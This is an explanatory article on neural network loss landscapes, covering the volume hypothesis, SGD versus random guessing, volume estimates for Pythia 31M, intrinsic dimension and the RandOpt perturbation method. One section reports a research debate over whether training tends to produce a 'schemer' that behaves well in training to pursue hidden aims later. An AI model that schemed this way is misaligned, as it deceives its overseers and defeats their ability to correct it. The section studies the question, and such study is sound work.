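| Distribution of the weight | Between −0.1 and 0.1 | Between 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| uniform from −5 to 5 | 2% | 20% |
| bell curve with standard deviation 1 | 8% | 0.13% |

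If each solution applies the same constraint to each of 100 weights, the second solution is 10¹⁰⁰ times as large as the first under the uniform distribution, but the first is 10¹⁷⁷ times as large as the second under the bell curve.

If the weights are unbounded, the volume of a solution's region is often infinite. Scherlis and Belrose trained a small network on images of digits in which some pixels were never used. The weights on those pixels could take any value without changing the network's behaviour, so the region around the solution extended to infinity. They therefore weighted volume by the distribution from which the starting weights are drawn. This is a natural choice, but *Hessian and Basin volume* raises the question of whether to use a normal distribution matched to the size of the weights at the end of training instead, and what to do if the weights are largest partway through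 training.

The choice of distribution for the random weights matters less for some networks. In a ReLU classifier without bias terms, doubling every weight in a layer doubles all the outputs, so the highest output stays highest. The share of random draws that classify the training data correctly therefore doesn't depend on the width of the distribution.

Researchers often use flatness, meaning low curvature of the loss around a solution, as a substitute for volume. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) explain why flatness can mislead in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*. Multiplying a ReLU network's first-layer weights by 10 and dividing its second-layer weights by 10 leaves its outputs unchanged, but makes the loss 100 times more sharply curved in the second-layer weights. The volume of a function does not have this problem, because it includes every setting of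 the weights that produces the function.

Function volumes are extremely uneven. Zhang and colleagues drew 100 million random parameter settings for a network with seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 neurons. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs, which can be labelled in about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways. Many labellings came up often enough for their frequency to be measured, whereas if all had the same volume, the draws would almost certainly never have produced the same one twice. The most common labelling gave the same answer to every input.

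### Comparing SGD with random sampling

The most direct test of the volume hypothesis is to train networks without gradient descent. Guess-and-check draws all the weights at random until they fit the training data, so it finds each function that fits in proportion to the volume of parameter space it fills. If 900 of every 1,000 draws that fit the data label new images the same way, guess-and-check will produce that labelling 90% of the time. This distribution over functions is the Bayesian posterior. If SGD produces the same distribution, the second ratio in the equation is close to 1.

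Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They ran SGD a million times from random starts, stopped each run once the network fitted all 10,000 training images, and recorded how it labelled 100 test images. Guess-and-check could never find a network that fits all 10,000 images, so they drew a million random networks from a Gaussian process, a statistical model of random networks in the limit of infinitely wide layers.

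There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, yet the same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the results under both SGD and random sampling. The frequencies of these labellings under the two methods typically agreed within a factor of ten. The 913 labellings that both methods found made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples. On average, SGD got 1.88% of the test images wrong, and the random samples 1.61%. Only about one in 8 × 10²⁴ possible labellings has at most three mistakes, so good solutions must fill a far larger share of parameter space than their number alone would suggest.

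Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement on clothing images and film reviews, and with several variants of SGD. The agreement was worse for an idealised gradient descent with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps. The labellings it found accounted for only 65.8% of what SGD produced on the digits, so the method of descent makes some difference.

However, the frequencies might agree merely because both methods tend to misclassify the same few images. Mingard and colleagues report that mistakes on different images were roughly independent, so the frequency of a whole labelling follows from the error rates on individual images. Two methods with similar error rates on each image will then produce each labelling about equally often, even if they search in quite different ways. The experiment is good evidence that random networks which fit the data usually generalise well (do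 well on new data), but weaker evidence that volume determines which solutions SGD finds.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, avoided the approximation by running guess-and-check directly. They used an image classifier with more than 10,000 weights, drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and trained on 2 to 32 images from two classes. Larger training sets would have needed too many guesses. If a random network's labels were coin flips, fitting n images would take 2ⁿ guesses on average, which is about 65,000 for 16 images, 4.3 billion for 32 and more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ for 10,000.

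The classifier was large enough to fit its training images perfectly and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. Guess-and-check rarely found such bad solutions, and its test accuracy was similar to SGD's. Chiang and colleagues concluded that volume alone lets networks generalise when data are scarce. But they compared only networks with similar training losses, after rescaling the weights to a standard size. They acknowledge that SGD does much better without this restriction, because most of the guessed networks have higher losses.

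### Where SGD adds something of its own

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced much of the similarity to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues used starting weights large enough to produce very large outputs. If a network scores the right class m higher than the wrong one, the slope of the usual classification loss with respect to m has size 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.27 at m = 1 but only 2 × 10⁻⁹ at m = 20. Once a network with such large outputs classifies its training images correctly, the gradient is close to zero and SGD practically stops.

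Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks with each method to tell 0 from 7, using 16 images. Guess-and-check reached an average test accuracy of 82.8%, and SGD from large starting weights reached 83.6%. SGD reached 96.3% with standard, smaller starting weights, while guess-and-check is unaffected by the scale of the weights. Starting SGD from guessed networks that already fitted every training image improved their test accuracy in almost every case. The solutions with the best test accuracy therefore fill only a small part of the region that fits the data, but SGD still finds them.

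Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network to see which improvements came from SGD and which from the architecture. Widening the layers improved the networks trained by SGD but barely changed the accuracy of guess-and-check or the probability that a guess fitted the data, so the benefit of width came from SGD. Adding layers lowered that probability and made the guessed networks less accurate. The networks trained by SGD also got worse or stayed about the same, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since all their training sets were tiny.

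*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) gives theoretical results for matrix factorisation, in which the network is a product of matrices and has to recover a target matrix from incomplete information. It proves that guess-and-check generalises worse as the matrices become wider, which makes it inferior to gradient descent in this setting, but generalises better with more layers. Depth had the opposite effect in the image experiments, so neither result gives a general rule about architecture. The most recent work on the question, *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), still describes the experimental results as seemingly contradictory.

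It also matters whether we compare single minima or kinds of solution, because many small regions can together fill far more space than one large region. Similarly, the isolated solutions of the binary perceptron far outnumber those in its dense clusters. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that training may therefore miss the largest minimum without contradicting the volume hypothesis. It also reports that the hypothesis can fail when data are scarce.

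### Estimating a probability of one in 10³⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰

Guess-and-check can't measure the volume of a language model because it would never succeed. Scherlis and Belrose instead worked outwards from a trained model, Pythia 31M, which is a small language model with about 31 million weights. They asked how likely a random draw from the distribution used to set its starting weights would be to land in the region around the trained model where networks behave almost identically, which they defined as an average KL divergence below 0.01. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities differs from another.

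Their method picks a random direction, moves the weights along it, and finds the distance r at which the behaviour changes too much. It finds r by repeatedly halving an interval, so each direction needs only a modest number of queries. For ordinary volume, the region has

V = (volume of a ball of radius 1) × (average of rᴰ over all directions).

For a bell-curve distribution, the method weights each point along the line by its probability density. The region includes only points that a straight line from the trained model can reach without leaving the region. All the calculations use logarithms because the numbers involved are too small for a computer to represent directly.

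The average of rᴰ is hard to estimate because it depends on a few directions in which the region extends unusually far, and random sampling almost never finds them. Take a region in 1,000 dimensions shaped like a stretched ball, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. Its volume is 100⁵⁰⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times that of a ball of radius 1. A random direction has a component along every axis, and the narrow axes limit the distance to the region's edge to about 1.41. The estimate from that direction is therefore 1.41¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰, which is too small by a factor of roughly 10⁸⁵⁰.

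Large overestimates are very unlikely. The average estimate over all samples equals the true volume, so the chance that an estimate is at least k times too large is at most 1/k. Scherlis and Belrose can therefore treat every estimate as a lower bound and every larger estimate as an improvement. They raised their estimates by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the extra sampling. They found these directions using a record of past gradients that the training method Adam already keeps.

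For Pythia 31M, the probability was about one in 10³⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Scherlis and Belrose compare this to correctly guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

Spread evenly over 31 million weights, this is a factor of about 10^11.6 per weight. The factor reflects both how precise the weights have to be and how far training has moved them from typical starting values, so it does not imply that every weight has to be right to eleven or twelve digits. If the starting distribution is a bell curve, for example, its density seven standard deviations from the centre is about 4 × 10¹⁰ times lower than at the centre.

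By the 1/p rule, a blind search for this particular region would take up to 10³⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ guesses. Counting equivalent networks with reordered neurons hardly helps. For a hundred layers of 1,000 neurons each, the number of orderings has about 257,000 digits, which removes fewer than 0.1% of the 360 million zeros. A looser standard of similarity doesn't help much either. The measured volume grows roughly as the threshold raised to the power D/2, so raising the threshold from 0.01 to 1 multiplies the volume by 10ᴰ and still leaves about 329 million zeros.

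We can't tell from this how many guesses a blind search would need to find *any* language model as good as Pythia 31M, because other good models may behave differently and occupy other regions, and the estimate for this one may be far too low. Training did find this model, so if the true figure is anywhere near the estimate, the gradient must have supplied an enormous amount of guidance. The estimate is therefore of very little use for predicting how long training should take.

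### Volume during training

Scherlis and Belrose also measured volume at different stages of training and found that it shrank as Pythia learned, quickly at first and then more slowly. Training therefore doesn't lead to the largest region of parameter space, which would contain networks that have learned very little. The volume hypothesis is useful only for comparing solutions with similarly low training loss.

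Scherlis and Belrose compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights. One was trained with an extra loss term that rewarded mistakes on a set of "poison" images, so it fitted the ordinary training images but did worse on new ones. This poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, because the extra term held back its learning, but it ended with the smaller volume, as the hypothesis predicts. The order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when the loss on the poison images also diverged sharply from the loss on ordinary new images.

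This result supports the claim that solutions which generalise badly fill less space. It doesn't show that SGD avoids them *because* they fill less space, since training produced one only after the extra term changed the loss. Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest version of the hypothesis, that training samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false. They find a weaker version more plausible, in which training chooses between separate regions in proportion to their volume but doesn't spread its results evenly within each region.

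### Degenerate landscapes

In theory, SGD can resemble a Bayesian sampler because of its noise. After SGD reaches a minimum, the random batches keep moving the weights around it. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that, with a suitable constant step size, these weights approximate samples from the posterior. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would behave like a standard sampling method if its noise were the same everywhere and equally strong in every direction. But in real networks, the noise is usually stronger in directions where the loss curves more steeply.

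*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* tests what happens when some directions have no curvature at all. A minimum with such a direction is called degenerate. The simplest comparison is between losses of w² and w⁴, which both have a minimum at zero, although only the second is degenerate:

| Loss must be below | Width of the region for w² | Width of the region for w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 | 0.2 |
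| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

As the limit on acceptable loss gets stricter, the degenerate minimum goes from 10 to 100 times as wide as the ordinary one. More data has the same effect for a Bayesian learner, because it lets the learner rule out weights whose loss is only slightly too high. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on the most degenerate minimum.

The experiments used models with one or two weights whose output is the input x multiplied by a polynomial p of the weights. The right multiplier was zero, and the labels contained random noise. On a single example, the slope of the squared error for a weight w is proportional to

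(p·x − label) × x × (the slope of p with respect to w).

At a minimum, p is zero, but the noisy label keeps the first factor of the gradient away from zero. If p = w, the slope of p is 1, so each batch moves the weight. If p = w², the slope is zero at the minimum, so no batch moves the weight.

In one dimension, SGD could escape from an ordinary minimum into a degenerate one if its step size was large enough. The share of runs left in the ordinary minimum fell exponentially with time, and nearly all runs ended up where the posterior was concentrated. How easily they escaped depended more on the step size and the sharpness of the minimum than on the height of the barrier. When both minima were degenerate, but to different degrees, no run escaped from the less degenerate one. More runs ended in the wider minimum, but only because more had started in its basin of attraction.

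With two weights, the minima can form a line that contains a more degenerate point. Whether SGD reaches that point depends on whether it can still move off the line. For example, p = w₁w₂ is zero along the line w₁ = 0. The slope of p with respect to w₁ is w₂, so wherever w₂ is not zero, the noise pushes the weights slightly off the line. The gradient then moves w₂ a little towards zero. After many repetitions, the weights approach the most degenerate point, where both are zero. If p = w₁²w₂ instead, its slopes with respect to both weights are zero everywhere on the line, so a run that reaches the line stays where it arrived.

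The simulations showed both patterns. In the first case, the runs moved towards the point that the posterior favours, but they slowed as they approached it and had not reached it by the end. In the second, they stayed spread along the line while the posterior became increasingly concentrated. The volume around a minimum therefore predicts where SGD ends up only if SGD can move between the candidates in the time available. The models have at most two weights, so we can't infer from them how often this condition fails in a large network, where there may be many more ways to move.

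### Tessellating Hills

Descent can also go wrong before it gets near a good minimum. The essay *Tessellating Hills* describes a simple landscape on which a feature that is weak at the start grows until it controls the search. There are 17 coordinates, x₀ to x₁₆, and the loss is

L = −x₀ + ε·[x₁s₁(x) + x₂s₂(x) + … + x₁₆s₁₆(x)],

where ε is a small constant. Each function sⱼ is a sum of a few random sine waves that depend on all the coordinates, so it forms a repeating pattern of hills.

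The first term lowers the loss as x₀ increases. If the other coordinates stay at zero, the loss is −x₀, which descent can lower without limit. The remaining terms add patterns of hills, and each coordinate xⱼ controls the height of its own pattern. A valley in pattern 1 might run diagonally, so that moving forwards along x₀ also increases x₁. Following the valley strengthens pattern 1, which deepens the valley and turns the search further in that direction. The essay calls a combination of patterns that strengthens itself this way a "demon".

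The slope for x₀ shows how this can stop the search:

−1 + ε·[x₁·(slope of s₁ along x₀) + … + x₁₆·(slope of s₁₆ along x₀)].

At the start, x₁ to x₁₆ are all zero, so the slope is −1 and x₀ increases steadily. Later the hills can cancel the −1. If ε were 0.01 and a single pattern with a slope of 1 cancelled the −1 alone, that pattern's coordinate would have to reach 100.

The essay reports one run of gradient descent with a constant step size and a little added noise. For about 2,500 steps, x₀ rose steadily while the other coordinates wandered. Between steps 2,500 and 4,000, several of the others grew rapidly as a self-reinforcing combination took over. The search then got stuck in a local valley, although much lower points lay further along x₀. It had entered the valley by following a feature that its own earlier steps had strengthened, so the valley's volume does not explain the result.

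Commenters disagreed about whether the patterns had competed. According to the essay, the patterns that reinforce themselves most strongly win out. One commenter reproduced the behaviour with a single pattern, which had no others to compete with. The essay's author replied that some random patterns did not trap the search, which suggested that selection still played a part. The commenter pointed out that in the example given, the ridges were exactly at right angles to x₀, and that progress slowed there too after about 15,000 steps. The search may just get caught on the first slanting ridge it meets. The published run doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

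Another commenter asked why real problems should contain patterns that grow stronger in the direction they push. The author agreed that the model was contrived and was little help in judging how common the effect is. Someone also asked whether local valleys would still trap the search in far more dimensions. A repeat run with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 steps appeared to be heading for a minimum, but the person who ran it wasn't sure the settings suited the larger problem. The example shows that gradient descent can get trapped this way on a smooth landscape, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the risk in training a network.

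### Counting arguments about scheming

Some researchers have used the number or volume of solutions to predict whether training will produce a schemer, a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines one such argument. The intended goal is fairly specific, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since good behaviour in training could help it achieve any of them. On this argument, there are more possible schemers than models with the intended goal, so other things being equal we should expect training to find a schemer.

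This version counts goals and gives each the same weight. Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version, in which the variety of possible schemers is only a reason to take scheming seriously until there is better evidence. Because the looser version doesn't specify a measure, it is harder to refute but can't be used to calculate a probability.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalise, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than succeed on both. In the experiment by Mingard and colleagues, more than half of all possible labellings of the 100 test images get between 47 and 53 of them wrong, while SGD averaged fewer than two mistakes. Counting functions equally therefore gives a badly wrong prediction. This is a strong reason not to count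 goals equally either, though it doesn't show that schemers fill a small volume of parameter space.

In reply, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and others argued for counting algorithms instead of functions and giving more weight to those with short descriptions. An algorithm that memorises the training data has a long description, so this measure correctly predicts that networks generalise. It might still favour a schemer, if a simple goal and a general ability to plan together have a shorter description than the intended goal. The dispute then depends on whether algorithms with short descriptions fill large volumes of parameter space.

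The essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes a related claim, that training favours models which search internally for ways to reach a simple goal. It argues that a short description is the wrong measure, because a network performs a fixed amount of computation and searching takes computation away from a better direct response. One commenter replied that simpler behaviours fill more parameter space, so gradient descent from a random start tends to find them, even though it never measures description length.

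The essay's author replied with a counterexample in which the network is a single square matrix. Some matrices discard information, which makes them simpler in a sense, and a single behaviour that discards information can fill more space than any single behaviour that keeps it all. But a random matrix almost never discards information, because the behaviours that keep it all fill far more space in total. The commenter had already acknowledged that the link between simplicity and volume fails if each setting of the weights counts as a separate behaviour. The link may hold for deep networks, where many settings produce the same behaviour, but the argument needs evidence about the specific behaviours being compared.

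Suppose there are a million possible schemers for every model with the intended goal, and that each extra bit in a model's description halves the volume of parameter space it fills. If a schemer takes 10 more bits to describe than the intended model, schemers have about a thousand times as much total volume as the intended model. If it takes 30 more bits, the intended model has about a thousand times as much volume as all the schemers together. We cannot determine which case is closer to the truth by counting goals, and nobody knows how many extra bits a schemer takes.

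Scherlis and Belrose hope that better volume estimates will eventually help detect scheming. Comparing the volumes of schemers and honest models would not determine the other ratio in the equation, which depends on the route training takes. Under the low-hanging fruit prior, for instance, SGD favours solutions whose parts are useful before the whole is complete. A hidden aim might then be hard to learn, whatever its volume, if it lowers the loss only once the model can also plan and recognise that it is in training. This obstacle is much smaller if training builds those abilities for other reasons.

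## Random directions and random subspaces around a starting point

The fraction of parameter space that a solution occupies matters when a search draws weights from scratch. Most searches instead start from a particular point, often the weights of a trained network, and explore around it. Their success depends on how many directions from that point lead to good weights, and a target with almost no volume can lie in nearly every direction. For example, an infinite plane in three-dimensional space has zero volume, but almost every straight line crosses it.

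### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, measured how much freedom a search needs. They fixed a starting point θ₀ and m random directions, u₁ to uₘ, and let training change only how far to move along each:

weights = θ₀ + z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + … + zₘuₘ.

The network still has D weights, but the search adjusts only m numbers. The slope for each z is the component of the full gradient along its direction, so SGD works as usual. Li and colleagues increased m until the network reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training and called that value of m the intrinsic dimension.

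Their toy example has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100. The loss is zero when the first group adds up to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. These are ten equations in 1,000 unknowns, so the solutions form a flat set with 990 dimensions. A random subspace of dimension m = 10 contains a solution, because ten adjustable numbers can satisfy ten equations, but one with m = 9 almost never does. The smallest m that works would still be ten if each group were a thousand times larger.

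Real networks also needed far fewer than D dimensions. On handwritten digits, the intrinsic dimension was about 750 for a fully connected network with 199,210 weights and about 290 for a convolutional network with 44,426 weights. On small colour photographs, a convolutional network needed about 2,900 dimensions. The 90% standard is lenient, since on digits it allows roughly one mistake in ten.

Later work found that tuning pretrained networks requires adjusting far fewer numbers. In 2020, Aghajanyan and colleagues tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases and reached 90% of full performance by adjusting only about 200 numbers. In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) cite a method that reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by training only 13 numbers in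 a Qwen2.5 model.

### Why success comes suddenly

A flat set that constrains s directions and leaves the other D − s free has codimension s. A random subspace of dimension m meets such a set if m is at least s, and almost never does otherwise. For example, a random line in three-dimensional space meets a given plane but almost never meets a given line.

Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks*, found a similar threshold in real training. They trained networks in many random subspaces of each dimension m and recorded how often the loss fell below a chosen level. The success rate rose from almost zero to almost one as m increased over a narrow range.

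A simple shape shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose the low-loss region constrains s directions but tolerates a total error of R in them, and the starting point is at distance L from its centre in those directions. A random subspace of dimension m captures about a share m/s of the squared distance, so the closest it comes to the centre is L√(1 − m/s). It reaches the region if that distance is at most R, which means

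m ≥ s(1 − R²/L²).

For s = 1,000 and a start at twice the tolerated distance, the threshold is 750, regardless of D. The share that a random subspace captures varies very little in high dimensions, so a 700-dimensional subspace succeeds less than 1% of the time and an 800-dimensional one succeeds more than 99% of the time.

Moving the start closer, to 1.25 times the tolerated distance, lowers the threshold to 360. Larsen and colleagues observed that a stricter target loss raises the threshold and a better starting point lowers it, as the formula implies. Their theory covers low-loss regions of any shape by measuring how large the region looks from the starting point. The theory addresses whether a subspace contains a good point, but not whether gradient descent will find it.

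### The wedge model

Fort and Jastrzebski (2019), in *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, proposed a landscape that accounts for this and two other observations. The straight line between two separately trained networks usually crosses a region of high loss, but a curved path of low loss often joins them.

In one toy model, the good weights form many intersecting high-dimensional sheets, or wedges. In a version with three weights, the sheets are the three planes on which one weight is zero, and the loss is the distance to the nearest plane. The points (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) both have zero loss, but the midpoint of the straight line between them, (0.5, 1, 0.5), has a loss of 0.5. A path made of two straight segments that meet at (0, 1, 0) stays on the planes, so the loss is zero all the way along it.

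With D weights, each sheet fixes s of them at zero and leaves the rest free. A random subspace meets the sheets once it has about s dimensions, just as a random line meets the planes when there are three weights. Fort and Jastrzebski used the model to predict that low-loss surfaces should join three or more trained networks, and then found such surfaces. This supports the model, but they chose its shape to fit earlier observations instead of deriving it from how a network computes. The model shows that the same landscape can have barriers between solutions and random subspaces in which solutions are easy to find.

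### What the best of N random steps gains

Training in a random subspace still uses gradients. A searcher could instead add random noise to billions of weights and keep the best result. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko, 2026) proved that the number of dimensions does not prevent this search from making progress, as long as the steps are small.

Let a be the gradient of the score and |a| its length. Near the starting point, a step ε changes the score by approximately a·ε, which is |a| times the distance moved along the gradient. Suppose each of the D components of ε is random noise with standard deviation σ. The step then has a length of about σ√D, and the cosine of its angle with the gradient is typically 1/√D. The factors of √D cancel, so the step moves about σ along the gradient, however many weights there are.

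More exactly, the change in score follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ|a|. The chance that one guess exceeds t standard deviations is roughly e^(−t²/2). By the 1/p rule, N guesses can be expected to reach the level where this chance is 1/N, so t = √(2 ln N) and

gain from the best of N ≈ σ|a|√(2 ln N).

Selecting among *N* random guesses for movement along the chosen task's gradient, *a*, leaves movement in perpendicular directions random. The typical change in a task with a perpendicular gradient therefore does not grow with *N*, so more guesses improve the chosen task without increasing the accidental damage to an unrelated one.

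A gradient step of the same length points entirely in the useful direction and gains σ|a|√D. For a network with 7 billion weights and 5,000 guesses, the two factors are:

| Step of length σ√D | Gain, in units of σ\|a\| |
|---|---|
| best of 5,000 random steps | about 4 |
| gradient step | about 84,000 |

Squaring the number of guesses, to 25 million, would raise the first factor only to 5.8.

The advantage of 20,000 to one assumes that the slope continues unchanged for the whole step, which is unrealistic. Suppose the score also curves downwards. Let h be the curvature along the gradient and T the sum of the curvatures in all D directions. A gradient step of length ℓ gains |a|ℓ − ½hℓ². The best length gives |a|²/(2h), and any longer step overshoots. A random step loses ½σ²T to curvature on average, so the best of N gains about tσ|a| − ½σ²T, which is t²|a|²/(2T) at the best σ. The ratio of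 the two best gains is

(T/h) / (2 ln N).

The ratio of the gradient step's gain to the best guess's gain depends on T/h, not on D. T/h is the number of directions as curved as the gradient direction that would account for all the curvature. If it is 1,000, the gradient step gains about 59 times as much as the best of 5,000 guesses. If it is 100, the ratio is only 6. Gradient descent can then take another step, so a small ratio does not mean random guessing would do as well over a whole training run.

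Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko looked for the range in which the linear formula applies by comparing the effects of a random step and its opposite. The slope changes the score in opposite directions for the two steps, while curvature affects both equally. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, the slope dominated at a σ of about 0.0001, and curvature dominated at larger values. Within that range, combining the best random steps raised accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions by about 10 points, but the same procedure yielded nothing useful on another task, ARC-Easy. Across 14 combinations of models and tasks, with models of up to 7 billion weights, the best single step gained at most 4.7 points, and in six cases it gained nothing.

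Restricting the guesses to a random subspace doesn't help. A random subspace of dimension m contains a share m/D of the squared gradient, but a step of fixed length is spread over m directions instead of D, and these effects cancel. A subspace helps only if it contains more than that share. In tests on small adapters (extra trainable weights attached to a frozen network), Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko made the network forget a task, retrained it briefly, and then searched from the point before retraining. Guesses within the span of the first ten retraining steps raised accuracy by 16.5 points, compared with 2.3 points for guesses within a plane built from the task's gradients at the same starting point. Because the better subspace can only be built after retraining, the result shows where useful directions lie but doesn't provide a practical way to find them.

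### How common are improvements near pretrained weights?

Gan and Isola measured the success rate of random steps directly. If s(θ) is the score of weights θ, the solution density for a margin g is

δ(g) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + g],

where ε is again random noise with standard deviation σ in every weight. They used σ = 0.005 and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. For each model, they tested 500 random steps on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of steps that matched or beat the original model rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown. Density also rose with model size for larger margins, such as an improvement of five percentage points.

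On a perfectly straight slope, half of all random steps go up, so a density near 50% would not by itself show that there are unusually many good solutions. The measurement also counts ties as successes. But such large random steps do surprisingly little harm to the biggest models. A σ of 0.005 moves a model with 32 billion weights a distance of about 900. It is also 50 times the σ at which Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found a roughly straight slope on the smallest model.

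The bell-curve model shows how strongly the density depends on that harm. Suppose random steps typically change the score by 2 points through the slope, and curvature subtracts a fixed amount from every step:

| Points lost to curvature | Chance of any improvement | Chance of improving by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 16% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 3 in 10 million | 3 in 10¹⁴ |

A five-point improvement takes about 160 guesses with no damage and about 3 × 10¹³ with ten points of damage, which in practice makes the search a needle-in-a-haystack problem. Gan and Isola describe small models as in this needle regime and large ones as surrounded by a "thicket" of improvements. A flatter landscape can move a model from one regime to the other without any new solutions appearing.

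The improvements were mostly specialised. Gan and Isola ranked 500 random steps on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry. The rankings for different tasks became less correlated as models grew, so a step that helped with mathematics often did nothing for chemistry or made it worse. Pretraining can produce this pattern because it minimises an average loss. Suppose two tasks have losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². Their average is lowest at w = 0, where any small move improves one task and harms the other.

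*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the search on a smaller scale, with 300 random steps per model, and offers a related explanation for the density of improvements. It argues that a random step succeeds when the region of weights that brings out a behaviour is wide enough to hit by chance. This leaves open why pretraining makes those regions wide.

### Three regimes in a small network

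Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a network small enough to examine closely. It predicts the next value of a curve from the recent ones, and can continue the curve by feeding its predictions back in. The training curves included straight lines, sine waves and square waves. They then made 1,000 random changes to the weights, with σ = 0.002, and looked for networks that continued a particular straight line well.

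The result depended on the earlier training:

- Without pretraining, small changes hardly affected the output. Larger changes did affect it, but none of the 1,000 networks continued the line well. This is the needle regime.
- After pretraining on a mixture of shapes, the changed networks continued the line in many different ways, and some of these were close to correct. This is the thicket regime.
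- After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already continued the line almost perfectly, so no change could improve it much. Gan and Isola call this the plateau regime.

The second case supports their suggestion that varied training data produces thickets. When the network has learned several kinds of continuation and the context doesn't determine which one applies, a small change to the weights can switch it from one to another. Gan and Isola leave open whether the same mechanism operates in language models.

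### RandOpt

Gan and Isola turned this kind of guessing into a training method called RandOpt. It makes N randomly altered copies of a pretrained model, scores each on a small training set, and keeps the best K. All K models then answer each new question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. The main experiments used N = 5,000, K = 50, 200 training examples and σ between 0.001 and 0.003. The search computes no gradients, and each copy can be tested independently, so with enough hardware all 5,000 tests can run at once.

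They compared RandOpt with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that use gradients to make rewarded answers more likely, and with evolution strategies, which improve the weights over many rounds of random changes. All the methods had the same training compute. These are the percentages of correct answers for the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights:

| Task | Original model | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt |
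|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 |
| GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 58.6 | 64.1 | 64.6 | 61.9 | 68.7 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 24.5 | 34.4 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 39.2 |
| MBPP (programming) | 69.5 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 75.9 |
| ROCStories (ordering sentences) | 54.7 | 49.0 | 56.3 | 64.5 | 56.5 |
| USPTO (classifying reactions) | 38.5 | 44.7 | 49.7 | 52.9 | 42.3 |

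RandOpt scores highest on the four mathematical tasks but not on the other three. It does worse on weaker starting models. On a model with half a billion weights, it scored 8.4% on Countdown, compared with 14.8% for PPO. It did not improve GPT-2, an older model with 0.1 billion weights, and its score stayed near zero at every model size when it started from untrained weights.

The table also compares 50 answers per question for RandOpt with one for the other methods. Cendra and colleagues report that, when the original model has 1.5 billion weights, the best single RandOpt model scores 67.9% on GSM8K and the vote of 50 scores 76.4%. PPO and GRPO reach about 72% with one answer, so they beat RandOpt when each method can answer only once. Gan and Isola found that voting helps the other methods too, and that evolution strategies with a vote reach 80.4% on the same test. They argue that many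 methods work after enough pretraining, and don't claim that RandOpt is the best. They also trained a single model on the ensemble's answers, and it scored 74.9%, which keeps most of the gain without the vote.

They caution that a random change to the weights can raise a benchmark score by fixing the format of the answers, without improving the reasoning. A benchmark may mark a correct answer as wrong because it isn't in the required format. For the 3-billion-weight model on GSM8K, they attributed 19.0 percentage points of the improvement to format and 12.3 to questions that the original model had answered incorrectly. On that breakdown, about 60% of the gain came from formatting.

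### Do the gains come from experts in weight space?

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reran the released code on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion weights. They confirmed the gains, which ranged from 0.7 points on ROCStories to 25.2 on Countdown. They then asked how much of the network RandOpt has to change.

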